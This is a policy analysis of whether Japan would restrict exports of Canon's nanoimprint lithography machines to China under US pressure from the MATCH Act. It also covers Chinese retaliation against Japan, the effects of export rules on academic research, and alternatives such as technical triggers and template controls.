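Japan would probably agree to keep nanoimprint machines out of China if Washington asked for nothing else, and it may already be blocking them through ordinary export licensing. The lost sales would be small. Chinese retaliation is a greater risk because it could hit far larger industries. But Washington is asking for much more. A bill that Congress may pass within weeks would give Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on a wide range of chipmaking tools.

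### Why the decision is Tokyo's

Canon makes the most advanced nanoimprint machine, DNP makes its templates, and Kioxia is testing it for mass production. All three are Japanese, as is NuFlare, one of the two leading makers of the electron-beam writers that produce master templates. Japanese suppliers also hold an estimated 48% of the market for chipmaking materials, according to Fortune (2024). The United States can't keep this technology from China unless Japan cooperates or American law reaches Japanese exports.

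American law could reach exports from Japan, but for now it mostly doesn't. In a December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from certain licence requirements, as Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto runs a Japanese company that sells export-control software.) The bureau exempted them because their governments belong to the multilateral export-control groups and have the legal authority to control the key tools themselves, though that authority does not oblige them to refuse every sale that Washington would refuse.

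If Canon wanted to ship a machine from Japan to a Chinese memory maker, it would apply to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for an export license. American officials would normally have no formal say, but they would still control anything Canon's subsidiary shipped from the United States.

Japan and the Netherlands had to push for their exemption. In July 2024 Washington warned its allies that it might apply a much harsher foreign direct product rule if companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML kept selling to China. Tokyo Electron's shares fell by nearly 7.5%. The two governments objected, and the United States exempted their companies from the next round of controls, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff*. Washington can threaten to withdraw the exemption if it wants more from them.

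### How Japan has tightened its controls

Japan's first big expansion, in 2023, followed talks with the United States and the Netherlands. Tokyo did not wait for the Wassenaar countries to agree, which was close to unprecedented for Japan, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*. It has added to the rules three times since:

| In force | What Japan added |
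|---|---|
| July 2023 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including immersion DUV machines |
| May 2025 | 21 items for advanced chips and quantum computing |
| October 2025 | Compulsory checks on who will use many unlisted chips and inspection tools, and for what |
| February 2026 | Equipment that contains certain reprogrammable chips |

Hamamoto says the May 2025 additions include nanoimprint machines and mask writers, but Huxiu found no separate entry for nanoimprint on Japan's strictest list. Hamamoto also checked METI's record of recent changes and found no 2026 amendment aimed at chipmaking equipment, though Huxiu reported one in March. Hamamoto's account looks more reliable because it cites the Japanese orders by number and date. Canon would need a licence either way, because of the older imprint entry that Japan shares with the other Wassenaar countries.

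Japanese exporters need a licence to send a listed item anywhere, even to a close ally. For 42 countries and regions, they can get a bulk licence with simpler procedures. They need an individual licence for roughly 160 others, including China, and METI will refuse one if it fears that the item will be put to military use. Chinese buyers can still get advanced equipment in principle, but Hamamoto says the standard for approval is high.

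The rules do not single out China. In early 2025 Japanese officials said they wanted to prevent military use, not to target particular countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*. The Japanese government also presents the controls as its own decision, made after talking to allies, even when American pressure is widely known.

This approach suits an early control on nanoimprint in some ways. METI could turn down Canon's applications without a new law or a public announcement, and Beijing would have little to protest about. But Washington couldn't easily check what METI was refusing, and a later Japanese government could start approving sales just as quietly.

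The test of military diversion is also hard to apply to an immature tool, because METI would have to find a military risk in a machine that can't yet make an advanced processor and that the buyer might want for flash memory or optical parts. American rules avoid this problem by presuming denial for the most accurate machines. Japanese officials could reach the same result by interpreting the risk broadly, but a company selling to a civilian buyer would have a better argument in Tokyo than in Washington.

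### What China did to Japan in 2026

Relations between China and Japan worsened in November 2025, when the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China announced export controls that applied only to Japan. On 24 February it put 20 Japanese companies and organisations linked to defence and aerospace on an export control list. It put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru and the electronics company TDK, on a watch list, which subjects their purchases from China to closer screening.

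Japan's trade minister called the January measures "entirely unacceptable", according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the February measures covered rare earths, the minister said their details remained unclear. In late June China imposed new controls on 40 Japanese entities, again putting half on its export control list and half on its watch list. It cited national security and the need for closer oversight of goods with military uses, according to *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026).

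In September China began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that fabs use to lay down thin films, to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2% of a shipment's value. China said Japanese companies were dumping the chemical, or selling it at unfairly low prices, and harming Chinese producers. The measure is provisional while the investigation continues. But ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the investigation as one of several measures against Japan since the Taiwan remarks.

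Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure form that chipmakers need, so the deposits also raise costs for Chinese fabs. The deposits may help Chinese chemical companies win those fabs as customers, much as a foreign export ban would.

China did not cite Japan's chip controls as the reason for any of these measures. The timing also suggests that Taiwan was the cause, because most of Japan's chip controls were already in force by November 2025. The chip dispute may have influenced China's decision to target dichlorosilane, but there is little sign that it started the campaign.

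China's responses to the chip controls themselves were milder. When Japan proposed controls on the 21 new items in January 2025, China's commerce ministry warned of supply-chain disruption and urged Japan not to harm economic relations. Even that protest had more than one cause, since Market Access Map, a trade-data service, records that Japan had also just announced sanctions on 18 Chinese firms for allegedly helping Russia.

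In July 2023, about six weeks after Japan finalised its first list, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. This is the clearest candidate for material retaliation over chips, but the United States and the Netherlands had also been restricting chip equipment, so it is impossible to say how much of it was a response to Japan.

#### What Japan stands to lose

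China probably wouldn't start a new trade dispute over nanoimprint machines that it has never been able to count on buying. But it already has the legal procedures to add Canon or DNP to its existing lists with a single announcement, and the current dispute makes that more likely.

Canon's lost sales are therefore a poor guide to Japan's risk. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a nanoimprint ban raised the chance of a serious Chinese embargo by five percentage points, and that the embargo would cost Japan ¥500 billion. The expected cost would be ¥25 billion, about nine times the yearly profit Canon would lose in the middle case of the earlier estimate. If the ban were quiet enough to raise the chance by only half a point, the expected cost would fall to ¥2.5 billion.

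An embargo could also hurt Japan's attempt to make leading-edge processors again. By February 2026 the government had put ¥100 billion into shares of Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, and 32 companies had invested another ¥167.6 billion. The trade minister called Rapidus a national endeavour that "cannot afford to fail". Rapidus would need a steady supply of materials, and the minister said Japan wanted to avoid relying too heavily on any one country for important materials.

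American support might offset some of this risk, but Tokyo has reason to doubt it. After China retaliated over the Taiwan remarks, Japan expected stronger backing from Washington than it got, according to analysts cited in The Star's *China’s pressure campaign tests Trump’s commitment to Japan* (2026). Japan also has trade disputes with the United States. In June 2026, METI (2026) listed measures that it might challenge at the World Trade Organization, including China's export control law and American tariffs.

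However, Japan may have less Chinese business to protect than it used to. Sales to China by the five largest Japanese makers of chip equipment fell 10% last financial year, the first fall on record. Nikkei Asia attributed the fall to China's promotion of its own industry, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026). If Nikkei Asia is right, Japanese equipment makers will keep losing Chinese customers whatever Tokyo decides about exports.

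### The MATCH Act's deadline

The MATCH Act will show how allies respond when Washington sets a deadline rather than just asking for cooperation. The bill directs American officials to identify the tools that China cannot make for itself and to negotiate with the countries that supply them. If those countries haven't adopted comparable controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American jurisdiction to their equipment. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors present the deadline as support for diplomacy. They also want to stop foreign companies from making sales that American companies can't.

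The Senate bill gives allies 150 days from the date it becomes law, with one possible extension. The House bill began with the same deadline, but a committee changed it to 240 days. If an ally missed the deadline, one option in the House version is to remove its exemption from existing American rules. The United States could lift the new restrictions once that ally adopted equivalent controls, and the law would expire after five years. The House version also dropped some equipment but kept all of entry 3B001, which includes nanoimprint.

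Japan could change its rules in 150 days, but only if it started almost at once. In 2023, Japan took 114 days from publishing a draft for comment to bringing the controls into force. At that pace, it would have 36 days to negotiate with Washington, consult Japanese companies and write the draft. The three countries reached their informal agreement in January 2023, so even that round took nearly six months from agreement to enforcement.

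It is also unclear what would count as comparable for nanoimprint. Japan already requires a licence for every machine. Washington might insist that Japan publish a policy of refusing licences for China, which would break with Tokyo's practice of not naming the country. Or the two governments could agree privately that METI will refuse them, which seems more likely to suit Japan.

#### The European objections

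The Dutch government has campaigned openly against the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). His priority was to get the bill removed from the annual US defence bill, because attaching it there made it much more likely to pass.

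European trade ministers discussed the matter on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, and the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). In September Jetten had been confident of reaching a workable agreement with Washington.

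Chinese state media have an interest in publicising a quarrel between the United States and its allies, but the officials made these statements publicly. The Europeans object partly on principle and partly for financial reasons. One Dutch member of parliament called the bill "disastrous for ASML", and Germany is home to two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. It is hard to tell which motive matters more. Restricting only an immature tool would remove most of the financial objection, but the Dutch complaint about sovereignty would still apply.

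Tokyo seems to have been much quieter. Hamamoto expects Japan to repeat its 2023 approach, coordinating with Washington in private while describing the result as its own decision. This approach may be easier for a government already in an open dispute with Beijing, since criticising the bill would annoy Washington and endorsing it would annoy China. Japan's quiet doesn't mean it agrees. Tokyo also gains from Dutch lobbying without joining it, because any concession on the deadline would probably apply to both countries.

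#### Where the bill stands

In early October the MATCH Act looked stuck. The House committee had approved it by 36 votes to 8 in April, but the full House had not voted on it. Senators had added it to their version of the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. But the Senate failed to get the 60 votes needed to start debating that version, and the House passed a defence bill without the act.

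Its prospects improved sharply on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported including the chip measures in the defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The deadline is again 150 days, but negotiators softened the rules on servicing. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of being banned from doing so.

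As of 4 December, the MATCH Act was not law, and Congress had not yet released the full defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably pass if it stays in the package. If it became law on 1 January 2027, Japan's 150 days would end on 31 May.

### Is an early control easier for an ally to accept?

Japan has a good financial reason to accept an early control, because Canon would lose few sales. Canon also has no known Chinese nanoimprint customers to abandon, which matters more now than it used to. IO+ reports that under decrees adopted in 2026, China can severely punish a foreign company for dropping a Chinese contract to comply with another country's sanctions. If Japan waited until Chinese fabs were running dozens of Canon's nanoimprint machines, Canon could face penalties in China for stopping supplies.

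Export controls are harder to justify politically when the threat is speculative, and Japanese officials would have no working processor to cite as proof of the danger. Washington would be asking Japan to restrict one of its most promising technologies because it might threaten a Dutch company's monopoly. American politicians helped keep Nikon and Canon out of EUV research in the 1990s, and Japanese officials might reasonably resent being asked to limit Canon's alternative too.

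Still, a ban on sales to China would leave Canon free to develop nanoimprint and sell it everywhere else. Japan's government also doesn't appear to be relying mainly on nanoimprint. It has put far more money into Rapidus, which uses EUV machines, and its aid for Canon's lithography production went to older optical tools. Tokyo might object more strongly if Kioxia adopted nanoimprint for mass production and Canon then wanted to sell the same proven machine to Chinese memory makers, so there is a case for asking Japan early.

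How Washington asks Japan may matter more than when it asks. A private request about nanoimprint would cost Japan little and leave the decision to METI. The MATCH Act combines nanoimprint with equipment that earns large sums in China for Japanese companies, several of which get more than 30% of their revenue there. Under a public deadline, Tokyo can't easily accept controls on nanoimprint without seeming to concede controls on the other equipment. Beijing would also have a public event to retaliate against.

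Allies also notice how the United States treats its own companies. Dutch critics point out that the US government let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Japanese officials could ask why Canon should forgo sales of a machine that might help to make such chips. Congress may soon weaken that complaint by passing the defence package, which would also bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

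## What would early controls do to research?

An early control on nanoimprint would leave most academic research legal, because American export rules exempt nearly everything that university scientists intend to publish. Universities and scientists might still give up work that the law allowed, as many seem to have done when the US government began investigating researchers with Chinese ties in 2018. Studies of those years found losses to research in both the United States and China, though the investigations were much broader than a control on one kind of machine.

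Research matters more for an immature tool than for a finished one. Nobody can build an immersion scanner from journal articles, so a fab that wants one has to buy it. Nanoimprint still depends partly on ideas from universities. Canon's method of jetting liquid resist and hardening it under a template came from the University of Texas at Austin, whose researchers founded the company that Canon bought in 2014. Directed self-assembly is even closer to laboratory work, since much of it consists of chemistry and recipes.

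### What the law exempts

American export rules don't cover published information, which includes patents, open conference talks and ordinary university courses. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers normally publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. The exemption applies before publication, so a professor can discuss an unpublished paper with a colleague in Beijing.

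This policy goes back to a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985, after a dispute about Soviet access to American science. The directive left fundamental research unrestricted and required agencies to classify any results that were too dangerous to share.

The exemption covers a project's results but not all of its inputs. If Canon lends a university unpublished drawings of its alignment system, the drawings remain controlled even if the university will publish everything it learns from them. A project also loses the exemption if a sponsor can veto publication, although the sponsor may check a draft for its own secrets or for ideas worth patenting. Equipment is never exempt, so a laboratory that wants to send a template to China has to follow the same rules as a company.

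Sharing know-how can require an export licence even inside the United States. If an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, this legally counts as an export to China, known as a "deemed export", unless that person is a permanent US resident or has asylum. A conversation can be a deemed export, and so can a close look at a machine if it reveals how the machine works.

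The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted deemed exports, meaning the release of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, from its 2024 controls on nanoimprint know-how. A Chinese engineer at a Texas laboratory could therefore work with technology that the laboratory could not email to China. The bureau probably wanted to spare American employers, who rely on many Chinese engineers.

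That exemption may help less than it seems, because the older entry for imprint tools, which overlaps with the 2024 ones, has its own control on technology that appears to include deemed exports. A cautious university would probably apply for a licence.

Japan and the European Union also exempt published information, but their research exemptions are narrower. They cover only basic scientific research, which seeks new knowledge and has no specific practical purpose. Improving a stamp's alignment is a practical purpose, so a project that is exempt in the United States might need a licence in Japan. Japan also tightened its deemed-export rules in 2022 to cover some people living in Japan who are under strong foreign influence, for example because a foreign government pays for their studies.

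### A student and a nanoimprint machine

A Chinese citizen on a student visa could plausibly use a machine like Canon's for doctoral research at an American university, because a university supports the Texas consortium that received a Canon machine in 2024.

| What happens | Is a licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The student reads Canon's papers and patents | No | They are public |
| The student runs the machine to pattern wafers | Usually not | The technology controls cover developing and producing the machine, not ordinary operation |
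| Canon gives the student unpublished drawings of the alignment system | Probably | The drawings are an input, and the older imprint entry appears to apply |
| The student finds a better way to align the template and plans to publish it | No | It is fundamental research |
| Canon funds the work and can block publication | Probably | The research exemption no longer applies |
| The student emails Canon's drawings to a friend in Hangzhou | Yes | This is an ordinary export, so the exemption for deemed exports is irrelevant |
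| The student takes a job at Prinano and uses general skills | No | The law controls particular technology, not experience |

Running the machine for four years may teach the student more than the drawings would. The student would learn what defects look like, when a template is about to fail and which adjustments waste time. A Chinese start-up would find this experience very useful, and the student could gain nearly all of it without a licence. A university could keep Chinese students away from the machine, but export law doesn't generally require that, and a policy based on nationality might break American anti-discrimination law.

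The student's supervisor has less freedom, because Americans have needed a licence since October 2022 to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. Spending a summer advising SMIC on its most advanced process would probably require one, even if no American equipment were involved.

The government worries about academic work because Chinese research may not stay civilian. The Bureau of Industry and Security points to Military-Civil Fusion, a Chinese strategy to remove the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. This is a fair reason to be careful about partners, but it applies to almost any useful technology, so it does little to help officials decide whether a paper on resist droplets is dangerous.

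### The MATCH Act's joint-research clause

The MATCH Act, a U.S. Senate bill, could affect research much more than the 2024 rule did. Under the bill, the United States and its allies would have to refuse nearly all exports of equipment with American content to any "covered facility". The term covers every facility of Huawei, SMIC, certain other Chinese chipmakers, and any Chinese company that makes or develops chipmaking equipment. It also covers the facilities of any entity that has a "joint development or research agreement" with one of these companies.

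"Any entity" would include a university. If a Chinese university had a research agreement with Prinano, the clause would cover all the university's buildings, including laboratories that had nothing to do with chips. The restricted items include foreign products that contain any American content or a chip presumably made with American tools. The university could lose access to foreign microscopes and computers because one professor was testing resist. It might drop the agreement, which would hurt Prinano, or keep it and buy Chinese equipment.

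The clause could also reach research centres in allied countries. The bill's restrictions on American exports apply only to covered facilities in China and other countries of concern, but what it requires of allies has no such limit. Read literally, the bill would require Japan to block the export of a Canon machine to a Belgian laboratory that had a research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. The senators probably didn't intend this, but a research centre's lawyers would have to take it seriously.

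Both chambers' texts also define servicing to include training, technical assistance and process adjustments. A foreign scientist who visited a Chinese toolmaker and helped tune an imported machine could therefore count as servicing it.

The joint-research clause may not survive. It is missing from the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the text that a House committee took up in April. Members adopted a further amendment that day (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026), but the clause was still missing in June from a version that its sponsor offered for the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

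The House texts still cover Chinese toolmakers' own facilities, but they refer to a "producer or manufacturer" of equipment, while the Senate bill also includes a "developer". The House definition might not cover a Chinese team that has a prototype but nothing to sell, which is a significant gap if the aim is to restrict immature tools.

Congress may also take longer to settle the wording than its leaders hoped in early December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego considers the bill too broad and thinks it may have to wait until 2027. The article doesn't say whether he objects to the research clause.

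### What happened to scientists after 2018

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against university scientists. Prosecutors accused many of them of hiding Chinese jobs or grants, not of stealing secrets. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, was asking universities about staff with undisclosed Chinese ties. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, after several of its cases against academics had failed.

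*The Impact of U.S.–China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, the scientists with colleagues in China became less productive than the others, especially when the measure of productivity took the impact of their papers into account. The gap was larger in fields with more NIH funding and more collaboration with China.

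The comparison group helps, because anything that hurt all international research should have affected both groups. But China closed its borders for longer than most countries during the pandemic, which could explain part of the gap in 2020 and 2021.

*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that the average quality of publications fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans, as did the quality of their co-authors. The declines were larger for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. The affected researchers also moved towards more basic research.

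Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied both America and China in *Building a Wall Around Science*. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who came became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, so America's allies gained some of the researchers it lost. These figures are easier to attribute to politics because they end before the pandemic.

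The same study found that scientists in China cited American work less, but their average productivity did not visibly change. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2–6% less productive. The result for China doesn't necessarily contradict Aghion and colleagues, because a loss among researchers with American partners might not show up in an average over all Chinese scientists. But it suggests that Chinese science as a whole can tolerate a good deal of separation from American research.

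Fear seems to have been part of the reason. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% of whom said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower.

#### How similar is an export control?

Estimates from studies of the China Initiative and the NIH inquiries are better treated as an upper limit on what a nanoimprint control would do than as a forecast. The China Initiative threatened individual scientists with prison, which is much more frightening than having to apply for a licence, and some scientists lost their jobs because of the NIH inquiries. An export control applies to listed technology, and someone who is unsure whether it covers their work can ask the government for a ruling. The studies also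 cover mostly medicine and other large fields, while only a few research groups work on nanoimprint.

Still, both policies can make people avoid legal work because they are unsure what the rules allow. In May 2019, soon after the US added Huawei to the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE stopped using Huawei employees as peer reviewers. It let them return a few days later, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. IEEE has its own lawyers and still misjudged the reach of a control on one company, so a small university department might easily do the same.

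Funding rules can restrict work that export law exempts. The Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* says the 2026 defence law continues a limit on Pentagon money for fundamental research when a researcher receives support from a listed foreign institution. For a professor who depends on Pentagon money, this limit may be a stronger reason to leave a Chinese project than any export rule.

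### Evidence from chip research

None of these studies examines lithography separately. The closest statistical evidence is Cao and colleagues' finding about listed Chinese firms that had worked with American inventors, but those firms were in many industries.

Imec is a Belgian research centre where chipmakers and toolmakers develop new processes together. In 2015 it set up a company with SMIC, Huawei and the American chip designer Qualcomm to develop a 14 nm process, and SMIC was producing 14 nm chips by the end of 2019. SMIC might well have developed the process alone, so it is hard to know how much its partners contributed. SMIC and Huawei are now on the Entity List, which would make a similar venture very difficult to license.

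Governments are also watching students near ASML. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the American ambassador had asked the head of Eindhoven University of Technology, which trains many of ASML's engineers, about its Chinese students. The concern is understandable, since former ASML engineers reportedly worked on China's EUV prototype. But those engineers learned their trade inside a company already covered by secrecy agreements and export rules, so keeping students out of university laboratories would not have stopped them.

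Conferences remain the easiest way to follow the field. Canon and its customers present overlay and defect results at open meetings, partly to persuade other chipmakers that nanoimprint works. If Canon kept these results secret, Chinese engineers would lose useful information, but so would potential buyers elsewhere.

### Who would lose more?

Losing foreign partners would probably slow Chinese work on nanoimprint somewhat. The effect would be largest for problems that people learn to solve by working together, such as template wear, and small for principles that are already published.

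The earlier model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. A ban on machines removes *a*, the chance that China succeeds with imports, while a restriction on research affects *b*, the chance that China's own programme succeeds. Suppose the allies had already stopped the machines, and that ending research ties made the Chinese programme a tenth less likely to succeed. If *b* were 5%, it would fall to 4.5%, and if Chinese success would do $100 billion of harm, the restriction would be worth $500 million. If *b* were 20%, the same proportional effect would be worth $2 billion. A restriction on research is therefore worth most against a strong programme, whereas a ban on machines works best against a weak one. But a strong programme may need foreign partners least, in which case the effect would be smaller than a tenth.

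But the controlling countries would also lose scientists. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, found that about nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017. At that rate, if the United States turned away 100 Chinese students, China would lose ten American-trained returnees and the United States would lose 90 scientists. The exclusion would break even only if each returnee were worth about nine times as much to China as each stayer was to the United States.

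That comparison is crude. Stay rates may have fallen since, and one returnee who founds a successful toolmaker could matter more than dozens of ordinary engineers. Some of the students turned away would go to Japan or Europe, where allies would still benefit from their work. But most of them might otherwise have helped American companies, and some would now do their research in China.

The allies would also lose findings from Chinese companies, which have run into many of the same template problems as Canon. Western researchers could still read Chinese papers, but they would hear less about failed experiments, which people rarely publish.

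The same contacts help allied governments judge how close China is to a working machine. Officials need that estimate to decide whether a ban on nanoimprint would do more good than harm. If research ties ended, governments would have to rely more on company announcements and intelligence reports.

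## What lies between an early ban and no control?

Governments could try to keep nanoimprint out of Chinese processor fabs without banning every sale. They could restrict the machines only once they reach a stated technical standard, withhold only the templates, or allow sales to makers of simple chips under conditions. They could also keep promising companies under friendly ownership, or let a ban expire unless officials renew it. Most of these options would cost vendors less than a ban. A technical standard could come too late, although it sounds the most precise, because China might need so few machines that it could buy them all before the restriction began.

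### Capability, buyer or component?

Analysts at the American Enterprise Institute want governments to control lithography machines by measurable properties, such as overlay and wavelength, because a buyer can promise to make simple chips and then make advanced ones. They also think such controls would spare officials from having to review every application or prove that an exporter knew about the misuse.

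McGuire also distrusts controls on named buyers, because Chinese chipmakers set up new companies faster than officials can list them. Some unlisted fabs with links to Huawei stand across the street from listed ones. McGuire would restrict every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. Officials could easily check whether a tool meets that criterion, but the rule would also stop sales to many fabs that make ordinary chips. McGuire considers that an advantage, because it would slow China's expansion in those chips too.

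Ball worries more about components, because Chinese companies can use uncontrolled parts to rebuild advanced tools, and suppliers may still sell China some parts of EUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute analysts agree that parts matter but would restrict whole machines first, because building a machine from parts is much harder than buying one. Reinsch and colleagues object mainly to unilateral American controls and want new incentives for allies to join shared ones.

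### A technical trigger for nanoimprint

With a technical trigger, officials would put a tool on a watch list and require a licence only once it reached set thresholds in production. Nanoimprint machines already need a licence, so for them the trigger would have to change the licensing policy instead, with officials approving most civilian sales before the trigger was met and refusing them afterwards. For a method that isn't on the lithography lists, such as self-assembly, the trigger could introduce the licence requirement.

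The strict American entry for nanoimprint uses overlay alone. A fuller trigger might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Measure | Possible trigger | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay | 2 nm or better | Average error plus three standard deviations, against an immersion DUV layer |
| Random defects | 0.04 per square centimetre or fewer | Average over a template's whole life, on a pattern as complex as a processor's |
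| Throughput | 10 wafers an hour per imprint unit | Average over a month, including template changes |

All three figures should come from the same run.

The overlay trigger has to be looser than the roughly 1 nm that leading-edge processors need, because a Chinese fab without EUV would accept worse. The American entry for electron-beam writers already defines overlay error as the average plus three standard deviations, according to Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, and the trigger could use the same measure. Canon's machine averages 2.2 to 2.4 nm on this measure, which would fall just short of the trigger but is already good enough for some advanced DRAM. If the allies also wanted to keep nanoimprint out of Chinese memory fabs, they would have to set the trigger at about 2.8 nm, and Canon's machine would already meet the overlay condition.

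**Defects.** With *n* stamped layers on a chip of area *A*, and *D* fatal defects per unit of area in each layer, the earlier yield formula becomes:

e^(−n × A × D)

A fab that stamped ten layers on an AI processor of eight square centimetres would need a *D* of about 0.02 per square centimetre to match the 20% yield estimated for SMIC's 5 nm process. If the designer splits the processor into two chips of four square centimetres each, *D* can rise to 0.04. Canon's worst reading was 0.03, but it was taken on simple rows of lines. The machine might therefore be close to this trigger or far from it, depending on the test pattern.

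**Throughput.** A throughput condition adds little protection, because a fab can make up for slow machines by buying more of them. Huawei's target for 2026 requires about 130,000 wafers, or 1.3 million passes through an imprint machine if the fab stamps ten layers on each. Nine machines could do this at 25 wafers an hour, running 70% of the time. At 10 wafers an hour, it would take about 21. The condition could also create a loophole, since a vendor could ship a machine that software limits to nine wafers an hour and remove the limit later.

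#### Who would measure?

Canon knows its machine's overlay, but it would have reason to report a figure just short of the trigger. Its customers know the defect rate, but chipmakers guard that figure closely. The Texas Institute for Electronics has a Canon machine and could run independent tests, but a research laboratory can't easily reproduce months of production.

Officials would probably need confidential reports from both the vendor and its customers. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), the version of the MATCH Act that its House sponsor offered for the defence bill, would let companies confidentially submit information for a yearly review of tools China can't make. Japan's economy ministry would be the natural body to collect reports on nanoimprint, since Canon, DNP and Kioxia are all Japanese.

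The words "in production" cause another difficulty. If SMIC were the first company to make processors with nanoimprint, the allies couldn't inspect its production line and might find out only when somebody took apart a finished chip. The trigger should therefore also count memory production and convincing test results outside China.

#### Buying before the trigger

Huawei's whole 2026 plan would need nine nanoimprint units. Canon's clusters have four units each, so a Chinese buyer would need three clusters, which would cost $75 million at the earlier assumed price of $25 million each. That is about 1% of the $5–7 billion that China spent on immersion machines in 2024, by the American Enterprise Institute's estimate. The buyer could therefore stockpile enough machines for the whole plan, perhaps in a single order.

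Machines sold before the trigger is reached would fall short of it, so the buyer would be counting on later improvements. The control would therefore have to cover upgrades, spare parts and templates for machines already in China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security similarly restricted software that lets less advanced machines make advanced chips. The American Enterprise Institute analysts call that restriction a meaningful speed bump, but say Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own tools for the job.

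Officials could also cap the number of machines each buyer receives before the trigger, and apply the restriction on the day a tool qualifies. Baumgartner's text would let the US government give allies more time to match its controls only after it reported what it had done to stop China from stockpiling.

A trigger would at first give China less reason to build its own tools, because Chinese fabs could buy from Canon instead of Prinano. But by the time the restriction took effect, those fabs might depend on nanoimprint, which is when it would help Prinano most. A low cap on early sales would reduce this problem, but a low enough cap would be close to a ban.

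### Parts, templates and materials

The American control list already covers resists for imprint machines and imprint templates for controlled chips. The allies could therefore let Canon sell machines to civilian buyers and block only templates with processor patterns. Canon would keep most of its potential sales, and DNP would lose template orders that Chinese chip designers might not have wanted to place abroad anyway.

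This would fail if a Chinese company could make its own master template, so the allies would also have to withhold the best electron-beam mask writers. That would be more expensive, because makers of ordinary chips need masks too. It would also push China to work on its own mask writers, which it needs for its other lithography programmes. Chinese engineers could also take apart the machines Canon was still selling.

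Controls on machine parts need even wider cooperation. McGuire says that toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several vendors, and that the United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers. American rules block sales to most Chinese toolmakers, but Japanese and other allied companies can still sell them most parts. Baumgartner suggests controls on electrostatic chucks (which hold the wafer in place), DUV light sources, optics and lasers. According to Xinhua, the German optics maker Zeiss has warned that the American measures would burden European companies disproportionately.

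It can also be hard to tell whether a part matters. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* repeats a Dutch television report that ASML sold a part to a Chinese military research institute in 2024. The Dutch government responded that not every component needs a licence. van der Lugt (2025), in *ASML deserved better*, objected that the reporters never identified the part or the machine it was for.

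Parts controls also become less effective as Chinese suppliers improve. A Chinese start-up has shown a prototype EUV light source with 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The prototype produces only 15 watts and is years from being usable, so its reliance on foreign parts for the other 10% may not be what limits it.

### Licensed sales for photonics and older chips

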